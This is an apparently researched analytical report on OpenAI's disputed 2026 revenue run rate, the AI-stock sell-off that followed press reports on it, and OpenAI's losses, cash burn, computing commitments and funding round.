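OpenAI is preparing a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity and plans to show ads more widely in ChatGPT, according to 박. A very successful launch could restart growth, but probably not in time to meet the year-end target. If the run rate started growing again on 1 December at the summer's 21% a month, it would be about $60 billion at the end of the year and would pass $70 billion in late January. At 12% a month, it would reach $70 billion at the end of February.

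OpenAI could still announce in January that it had reached $70 billion. That figure would depend partly on which days the company annualized and whether it had started counting partner sales in full. The choice of days matters more than usual in December because advertisers spend heavily before Christmas and many offices close after it. Readers could test the claim against fourth-quarter revenue. If that revenue is near $12.5 billion, most of the claimed growth must have come in the last weeks of the year or from a change in what OpenAI counts.

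## What the fall in AI shares shows

On 8 October, shares in the companies that supply OpenAI with chips and computing power fell by more than the wider market's decline can explain. But the fall is weak evidence of how much revenue OpenAI had. Investors were also worried about oil and borrowing costs, and some of the selling may have come before the FT published its story.

### The trading day

US share indexes opened lower that Thursday and fell faster after the FT's report, according to Wheatley. Oil prices had jumped on reports that the Trump administration was considering large-scale military operations against Iran, and yields on US government bonds, which influence what companies pay to borrow, were near their highest in years, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*. In the early afternoon, President Trump wrote that the US would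 not attack Iran before the midterm elections, and oil prices lost part of their gain.

APA's *US-Börsen schließen überwiegend tiefer, Nasdaq unter Druck* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, fell by as much as 2% after the FT's story and closed 1.39% lower. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 1.25%. 鲍 puts the Nasdaq's loss at 1.4%, probably because of confusion between the two indexes. Otherwise the published closing figures agree closely, including those in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026).

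| Index or share | Wheatley | Second figure | Source of second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −1.25% | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −0.47% | Xinhua |
| CoreWeave | −8% | Nearly −8% | 鲍 |
| Oracle | −5.5% | Slightly worse than −5.5% | 鲍 |
| Intel | −5.3% | Worse than −5% | 鲍 |
| AMD | −4% | −3.9% | Kiplinger |
| Broadcom | −4% | Worse than −4% | 鲍 |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −2.9% | Kiplinger |

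Two makers of optical parts for data centres fell even further, with Applied Optoelectronics down 13% and Coherent almost 10%. There was little sign of alarm outside technology. Six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, and the Dow Jones index gained 0.1%. Alphabet, which owns Google and competes with OpenAI, lost only 0.6%.

The FT's story may not have caused all of this. Moadel (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* that CoreWeave was already down 7% and Oracle 5% by 1:45 p.m. in New York, and blamed borrowing costs. If the FT published after that, its story could have caused only about one percentage point of CoreWeave's fall and half a point of Oracle's. Xinhua wrote of "late-day declines" in chip shares, which would fit an afternoon story.

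Borrowing costs don't explain the whole day well either. The yield on 30-year government bonds reached a 24-year high during trading but ended the day lower, and the 10-year yield also fell. If high yields had been the main problem, Oracle and CoreWeave should have recovered a little as yields came down, but both closed lower than they were at 1:45 p.m.

### The days after

On 9 October the Nasdaq Composite gained 172.83 points, almost exactly half of what it had lost the day before, and the S&P 500 more than made up its loss. The Associated Press' *Wall Street finishes its record-setting week with gains* (2026) reports these figures and attributes the rise partly to the health insurer Humana and to owners of mobile phone towers. Chip shares were still weak, according to TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs*. The rebound in the indexes therefore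 doesn't show that investors had changed their minds about AI.

The following week, the Nasdaq lost 4.5% and the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, the worst week for both since June, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). That Friday, Micron fell 5.6% and Intel 5.8%, more than either had lost on 8 October, as investors worried about how long the AI building boom would last.

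That week's losses should not be counted as part of the effect of the FT's report, because other news had arrived in the meantime. The Nasdaq fell 1.9% on Wednesday 14 October after figures showed that inflation had accelerated. According to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), investors then expected higher interest rates, which could slow the construction of AI data centres.

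### Why OpenAI's suppliers are exposed

Oracle has agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power worth $300 billion over five years, according to The Next Web. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate in September. The payments don't have to be equal each year, and OpenAI can also pay with money it raises from investors. But lower revenue makes raising money harder, so a supplier has reason to care about OpenAI's sales even when the next payment is safe.

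The contract is also very large for Oracle. At the end of November 2025, the company had $523 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet recorded as revenue, and OpenAI accounted for $300 billion, or 57%, according to Asianet Newsable. Oracle's revenue over the previous four quarters was about a ninth of the $523 billion, or roughly $58 billion. In an average year of the contract, OpenAI alone would pay Oracle about as much as all its customers together paid in those four quarters. Oracle said in February that it remained highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments.

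CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has contracts with OpenAI worth about $22 billion. That is far less than Oracle's, but CoreWeave is a much smaller company and has borrowed heavily to build its data centres. Moadel points out that interest is due straight away, while revenue from contracts arrives over several years. Oracle has borrowed too, and planned to raise up to $50 billion in debt and new shares in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) asked what would happen to infrastructure built for OpenAI's expected demand if OpenAI's funding came late or depended on conditions.

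Debt makes a company's shares more sensitive to bad news. Suppose a company owns data centres worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion, so its shares are worth $40 billion. If investors decide that the data centres are worth 2% less, the debt stays the same, so the shares lose $2 billion, or 5% of their value. Without the debt, they would have lost 2%.

Chipmakers are less directly exposed. If OpenAI doesn't buy a chip, Nvidia can sell it to another customer, at least while chips are scarce. Nvidia loses sales if OpenAI's weakness reflects weak demand for AI in general, or if cloud companies that expected OpenAI's business cancel their orders. Nvidia's smaller fall on 8 October is consistent with this lower exposure, though Intel's 5.3% drop isn't.

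### Measuring the effect of the news

Shares rise and fall with the market every day, so Oracle's loss of 5.5% is not in itself a measure of what the FT's report did. Economists use a method called an event study to separate a share's own move from the market's:

expected move = sensitivity to the market × market move

abnormal return = actual move − expected move

A share with a sensitivity, often called beta, of 1.5 typically falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Researchers estimate sensitivity from daily price moves over some months before the event. This calculation instead assumes plausible values of 1.5 for Oracle, a large technology company with a lot of debt, and 2.5 for CoreWeave, which is smaller and riskier.

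With the Nasdaq Composite as the market, Oracle's expected move is 1.5 × −1.25%, or −1.9%. Subtracting that from the actual −5.5% leaves an abnormal return of −3.6%. The table also shows the calculation for CoreWeave and with the S&P 500 as the market.

| Share | Actual move | Expected, from Nasdaq | Abnormal return | Expected, from S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −5.5% | −1.9% | −3.6% | −0.7% | −4.8% |
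| CoreWeave | −8% | −3.1% | −4.9% | −1.2% | −6.8% |

Different assumptions about sensitivity to the Nasdaq would change these numbers but wouldn't reduce them to zero. For the Nasdaq's fall to explain all of the drop in each share, Oracle would need a sensitivity of 4.4 and CoreWeave one of 6.4, which are implausibly high.

The choice of index is a harder problem. Large AI companies make up a big part of the Nasdaq, so the FT's report helped to pull the index down. Subtracting the index's move therefore removes some of the effect the method is meant to measure, so the Nasdaq figures are probably too small. Using the S&P 500 reduces this problem but leaves more of the day's general fall in technology shares in the result, whatever its cause.

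An abnormal return also reflects any other news about the company, and chance. To judge whether it is unusual, researchers compare it with the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. A common rule is that it should be at least twice the standard deviation of those returns, a measure of their typical size. Oracle's −3.6% would meet that threshold only if its standard deviation were 1.8% or less, and CoreWeave's −4.9% only if its standard deviation were about 2.4% or less.

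Both shares can also rise that much. On 3 November CoreWeave rose 7.16% and Oracle 5.85% while the Nasdaq gained 0.83%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Climbs 7.16% as Nasdaq and S&P 500 Finish Higher*. With the same sensitivities, their abnormal returns were +5.1% and +4.6%, slightly larger in size than on 8 October. One day doesn't establish what is normal, but it is a reason not to treat the October falls as extraordinary. The number of AI shares that fell together is better evidence of common news than the size of the falls, though these shares tend to move together anyway.

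Even if the whole abnormal return came from the FT's report, investors needn't have changed their minds very much. Suppose the OpenAI contract accounts for a third of a supplier's value, and investors raise their estimate of the chance that OpenAI pays nothing from 10% to 20%. The contract loses a ninth of its value, and the supplier's shares fall by 3.7%. (These numbers are invented, and a partial default would be more likely than a total one.)

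### The falls of 28 April and 4 December

AI shares also fell after The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI was missing internal targets, and again after it reported in December that revenue was flat. Neither report involved a change in how anyone counted revenue, so both days are useful comparisons.

Published figures for share price falls on 28 April conflict. The Next Web reports that Oracle fell 7.7% and CoreWeave 7.4%, but Fedec (2026), in *S&P 500 and Nasdaq Close Lower*, reports that Oracle closed down just over 3%. The market data site Barchart lists CoreWeave among shares that closed down more than 5%, below the chip designer Arm, which fell more than 7%. The Next Web's higher figures may come from earlier in the day. SoftBank, which has committed $60 billion to OpenAI, fell 9.9% in Tokyo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Market slumps as OpenAI reportedly misses internal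 targets for active users*. The table's April figures for the index and Nvidia come from Investment Executive's *Sinking AI stocks and rising oil prices weigh on Wall Street*.

For December, Forlini gives prices from the middle of the afternoon, so the closing moves may have been different.

| | 28 April | 8 October | 4 December, about 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.9% | −1.25% | – |
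| Nvidia | −1.6% | −2.9% | −8% |
| Oracle | Worse than −3% | −5.5% | – |
| CoreWeave | Worse than −5% | About −8% | −12% |

With the sensitivities assumed above and the Nasdaq as the market, Oracle's abnormal return on 28 April was at least −1.7% and CoreWeave's at least −2.8%. Both were smaller than in October, even though the April report was about real shortfalls.

The indexes also recovered quickly from their April losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were both at new records two days later, after Alphabet announced a profit far above analysts' expectations and its shares rose 10%. Evidence of strong AI demand from one big company seems to have outweighed doubts about another. There was no comparable good news in the week after the October fall.

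The December fall was the largest, but OpenAI wasn't its only cause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the day before, and Forlini reports that the turmoil around Nvidia was also pushing AI shares down. The relative losses support this. CoreWeave fell about three times as much as Nvidia in April and October, but only one and a half times as much in December. If the earlier ratio had held when CoreWeave lost 12%, Nvidia would have lost about 4%, so about half of Nvidia's fall may have come from the hearing. This estimate is crude, especially because CoreWeave depends on Nvidia's chips and the hearing could have hurt it too.

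Anthropic had gone public in November, and its shares were roughly flat on 4 December. They should have fallen with the others if investors had simply decided that people wanted less AI, and risen if investors thought customers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. The flat price could mean that these effects cancelled out, or that investors already knew about Anthropic's lead. Either way, the December fall looks more like a reaction to bad news about OpenAI and its suppliers than to bad news about AI demand as a whole.

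### Explaining the October fall

Investors use OpenAI's revenue to gauge demand for AI, so on 8 October they may have concluded that demand was weaker than they had thought. This would explain why companies such as Micron fell as well as those with large OpenAI contracts. But it requires investors to have believed the $70 billion figure, which had come out only nine days earlier, on 29 September. If they did believe it, AI shares should have jumped then. If shares didn't jump, giving up the figure shouldn't have made them fall much either. Investors also learned that OpenAI's run rate had grown 77% in a quarter, which suggests strong demand.

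Some investors may instead have mistaken a difference in definition for a loss of revenue. Baystreet.ca's *OpenAI’s Revised Revenue Figure Sinks A.I. Stocks* said that OpenAI had announced a revised figure and had itself reported $68 billion a month earlier. OpenAI had announced neither number. Anyone who relied on such an account could have thought that OpenAI had lost $18 billion of sales.

If that mistake had caused most of the fall, AI shares should have recovered once people understood it. News outlets were explaining the difference between gross and net revenue by the evening of 8 October, yet chip shares stayed weak the next day. This is not conclusive. Ordinary partner fees can't account for a $20 billion gap, so a careful investor might have doubted the explanation and stayed worried.

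There is also good evidence that investors were ready to sell regardless of OpenAI's revenue. The S&P 500 had set a record two days earlier, and the 10-year bond yield had recently touched its highest level since 2002. AI shares had already slid worldwide in mid-September after industry leaders called for a slowdown in AI development, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. They kept falling after 8 October. The Nasdaq lost more on both 14 and 16 October than it had on 8 October, and on 22 October it dropped 2.6% in what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called "the latest shudder for AI stocks".

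April looks similar in this respect. The main index of chip shares fell 3.6% on 28 April, the day after an 18-session winning streak ended, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. After such a long rise, many holders have profits to protect and need little reason to sell.

Investors' readiness to sell can't fully explain the falls, since they deepened after the FT's report while oil prices were easing. Most likely, the report gave nervous investors a reason to sell the shares they already considered most at risk, and some of them also misunderstood it. Comparing minute-by-minute prices for Oracle and CoreWeave with the exact time of publication would show how much of the fall came after the report. Prices around 29 September would show whether investors had ever taken the $70 billion seriously.

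## What the revenue means for losses, cash and valuation

OpenAI was trying to sell new shares while its suppliers' shares were falling. In September it had set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Those valuations and OpenAI's losses look smaller against a run rate of $70 billion than against one of $50 billion, but using the higher figure doesn't add to the company's cash.

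### Price compared with revenue

The table shows both of OpenAI's asking prices as multiples of different revenue figures. The 2027 forecast comes from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| Revenue figure | Multiple at $1.4 trillion | Multiple at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| About $27 billion, estimated for the year to September 2026 | 52 | 46 |
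| $35 billion, projected for 2026 | 40 | 36 |
| $50 billion, the run rate given to investors | 28 | 25 |
| $70 billion, the leaked run rate | 20 | 18 |
| $105 billion, forecast for 2027 | 13 | 12 |

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times OpenAI's $50 billion run rate, 46 times the revenue it has already earned, and 12 times the revenue it hopes to earn. Some investors subtract a company's cash from the price, because a buyer gets the cash too. Subtracting about $130 billion lowers the run-rate multiple from 25 to 22.

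An investor who was willing to pay 20 times revenue, and believed the $70 billion figure, would have valued OpenAI at $1.4 trillion. The same multiple of $50 billion gives $1 trillion, which is 29% less. The asking price fell by only 11%, so investors can't have just applied a fixed multiple to the lower figure. They may never have accepted $1.4 trillion. On 19 September, ten days before the $70 billion figure leaked, 凤凰网's *AI太烧钱* (2026) reported that investors had discussed a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI wanted more. OpenAI later settled for a price close to $1.2 trillion.

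OpenAI looks expensive next to Anthropic. According to the FT, as Dina relays it, Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion and was worth $1.4 trillion by early December. The December figure is about 18 times the $80 billion run rate that Sacra estimates for October, or 19 times after deducting partner fees at the 2025 rate. OpenAI was therefore seeking a valuation about a third higher per dollar of revenue, although it was smaller, lost far more money and had stopped growing. An investor in both companies told the FT that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

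Forlini, by contrast, reports that Anthropic's shares were 45% above their listing price on 4 December. That would value the company at almost $2.2 trillion, or 27 times its October run rate, and make OpenAI look slightly cheap. The two accounts are only two days apart and can't easily both be right. Anthropic is now listed, so readers can check its share price directly.

### Losses and the effect of gross counting

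OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which excludes share-based pay, rose in the third quarter even though the company's margin improved. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and costs are revenue plus the loss.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted costs | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 150% | 109% |

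Revenue grew by almost 50% and costs by only 24%, so OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. But its total loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion.

The margin could improve again in the fourth quarter even if monthly sales stay flat and the loss grows. Flat monthly sales would bring in $12.5 billion for the quarter. If costs rose by another $4.1 billion, the loss would also be $12.5 billion, for a margin of −100%.

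Pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue. Companies leave this cost out because they don't pay it in cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a year of such pay would give employees about 0.8% of OpenAI. The $13.5 billion is also the right figure to compare with Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic made an adjusted profit, with a margin of 15%, as Dina reported in November.

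Counting partner sales in full would improve OpenAI's margin without reducing its loss. Suppose that OpenAI added $4 billion of third-quarter sales made by a partner to its revenue, and the same $4 billion, which the partner keeps, to its costs. (The amount is hypothetical.)

| Billions of dollars | As reported | With $4 billion of partner sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Adjusted costs | 20.9 | 24.9 |
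| Adjusted operating loss | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Margin | −109% | −78% |

The 31-percentage-point change is three-quarters the size of the real improvement between the two quarters. The effect is reversed for a profitable company. Anthropic's adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of its recorded revenue and 16% of its revenue after deducting partner fees. An investor in OpenAI should check that the definition of revenue hasn't changed before treating a better margin as an improvement.

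### Loss, cash burn and commitments

Headlines about OpenAI's finances mix several kinds of figure, which can differ greatly. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives numbers from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the FT also verified. The cash burn in the table comes from *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

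| Measure for 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash burn | $8 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.5 billion |
| Net loss before other owners' share | $60.4 billion |

The two net losses are so large mainly because of a $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which give their holders a claim on the company's shares. These claims gain value when the company does, and accounting rules can require the company to record that gain as a loss even though it pays nobody. The eightfold increase in Zitron's headline compares net losses, so it mostly reflects this charge. The operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.5, so the operating margin improved from −237% in 2024 to −160% in 2025.

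Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. It can be much larger or smaller than the operating loss, as these invented transactions show.

| Transaction | Operating loss | Cash burn | Future payments owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract for $10 billion of computing power over five years | – | – | +$10 billion |
| Pay $1 billion of it in advance | – | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |
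| Use $500 million of the computing power already paid for | +$500 million | – | – |
| Give employees shares worth $200 million | +$200 million | – | – |
| Buy servers for $600 million and use them for six years | +$100 million a year | +$600 million | – |

Paying late has the opposite effect to paying in advance, because a cost can be included in the operating loss before any cash leaves the company. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron.

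OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for 2026. The forecast rose by $20 billion even though 杨 puts expected 2026 revenue about 16%, or roughly $5 billion, above the earlier forecast, so OpenAI must be spending about $25 billion more than it planned. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

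The commitments are larger still, though their size is uncertain. 박 cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade. In *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, 鲍 and 张 describe the same number as OpenAI's forecast of its computing spending by 2030, raised from about $600 billion. The difference matters because a company can cut a forecast on its own but needs the supplier's agreement to get out of a contract. Most of the money seems to be under contract. OpenAI has agreed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, which together with Oracle's $300 billion makes $688 billion. The Amazon deal runs for eight years, so some of that spending falls after 2030, and the Microsoft deal has no published timetable.

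The $750 billion covers several years of spending, so it is more useful to compare it with the revenue OpenAI expects over the same period than with the $50 billion run rate, which is one year of sales and gives a ratio of 15. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and $840 billion in total for the five years, according to 凤凰网. It also put computing and infrastructure costs at $856 billion, so it expected to spend slightly more on computing than its total revenue, before paying for anything else.

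OpenAI nevertheless forecast cash burn of only $278 billion over those years, down from the figure of about $305 billion it forecast in May. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) explains that partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI doesn't pay for these data centres when they are built but will probably pay to use them later, so the lower burn doesn't mean computing power has become cheaper.

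### How long the cash could last

OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박, and Forlini's source gives the same amount. That is hard to reconcile with an expected burn of $45 billion for the year. OpenAI began the year with about $25 billion in cash, judging by Zitron's figures, and in March investors committed another $122 billion. If all of that money had arrived, OpenAI had used only about $17 billion by the end of September and would have to burn $28 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $45 billion, compared with $3.7 billion in the first quarter. OpenAI may have borrowed money since the start of the year, or the $130 billion may include investments that the $25 billion leaves out.

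Even in that case, OpenAI would start 2027 with about $102 billion, before any new funding. After burning $40 billion that year, it would have $62 billion left. If the July forecast of $278 billion for the five years still holds, the remaining three years account for $193 billion, or about $64 billion a year. The cash would then last until about the end of 2028. This rough calculation matches OpenAI's presentation, in which the March money runs out in 2028.

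The $20 billion that OpenAI is trying to raise would make its cash last less than four months longer, so the company could manage without it for now. The share price in this round matters more than the money raised, because investors in later rounds and in the listing will compare their price with it.

All of this depends on OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027. If its run rate were still $50 billion in December, OpenAI would need to grow about 11% a month throughout 2027 to take in $105 billion, and would end the year with a run rate of about $175 billion. It grew at almost exactly that pace on average between August 2025 and September 2026, but it would have to keep that up from a base four times as large, after two months of no growth.

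The next table shows estimates of how much cash OpenAI would burn if it grew more slowly. In 2025 it spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering its services. The lower estimate assumes that each dollar of missed sales cuts its costs by 57 cents, and the higher estimate assumes that its costs stay the same.

| Growth per month in 2027 | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | $105 billion | $40 billion |
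| 5% | $70 billion | $55 billion to $75 billion |
| None | $50 billion | $63 billion to $95 billion |

The computing contracts make the higher figures more likely, because OpenAI may owe the money whether or not customers use the capacity. Managers would presumably cut other spending long before the cash ran out, so the last row describes a risk more than an expected outcome.

### The funding round and the listing

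In June, OpenAI was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It then turned to private investors instead. It sought $30 billion in September, but demand was weak, and at the end of October the FT reported that it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The FT report came before GPT-6.2 was released and more than a month before the press reported that revenue had stalled, though investors in the talks may have seen October's sales.

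The Straits Times reported in November that OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of the round. A day later CNBC put the amount at $15 billion, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The lower figure seems safer, because the FT, which had spoken to six people familiar with the fundraising, was still using it on 1 December. By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a financial adviser told the FT that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

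Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that, besides their complaints about revenue, the investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was burning cash. Landymore also points to a wider slump in AI shares, for which OpenAI isn't responsible.

Anthropic's listing gave those investors an alternative with published accounts and shares they can sell on any trading day. It raised $81 billion according to 박, or more than $100 billion according to Dina. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, above the target of $1.4 trillion from less than two weeks before. Several outlets called the valuation disappointing because investors had once expected $2 trillion.

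OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the FT that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly. At the multiple of 19 calculated above for Anthropic, a run rate of $50 billion would give a valuation of about $950 billion. OpenAI would need a run rate of about $66 billion to justify $1.25 trillion at that multiple.

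### Whether the plan can work

OpenAI has argued that its cash allows it to plan for long-term growth. It can cover its expected burn through 2027 without raising more money, which few companies with losses this large can do. Its losses have also shrunk relative to revenue, from 237% in 2024 to 135% in the third quarter of 2026, including pay in shares. If revenue triples next year as forecast, the company will burn 38 cents for each dollar of sales, compared with about $1.29 this year. It could then list its shares with a much stronger case to investors. The FT considers it too soon to say that OpenAI has missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

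But OpenAI has forecast its own spending poorly. Its expected cash burn for 2026 rose by 80% within ten months, even though revenue that year beat the February forecast. A similar error in 2027 would raise that year's burn from the forecast $40 billion to $72 billion. OpenAI also expects that it will have to cut some prices to compete with Anthropic and with models that anyone can download, so usage will have to grow even faster for revenue to triple. Borrowing to get through a bad year would be expensive, because none of the major agencies has given OpenAI a credit rating.

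Anthropic's results weaken the argument that an AI company has to lose this much money to grow fast. In the third quarter its revenue grew by about the same percentage as OpenAI's, and it had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion, according to 杨. OpenAI may be buying computing power that will give it an advantage later, but investors can't yet see that advantage in its sales.

The optimistic case is sound for 2027 but much weaker after that. OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money that year unless its sales stay flat and it refuses to cut spending. From 2028 it will probably need large amounts of new money even if it meets its revenue forecast, and that money will have to come from the kind of investors who hesitated over $20 billion this autumn.
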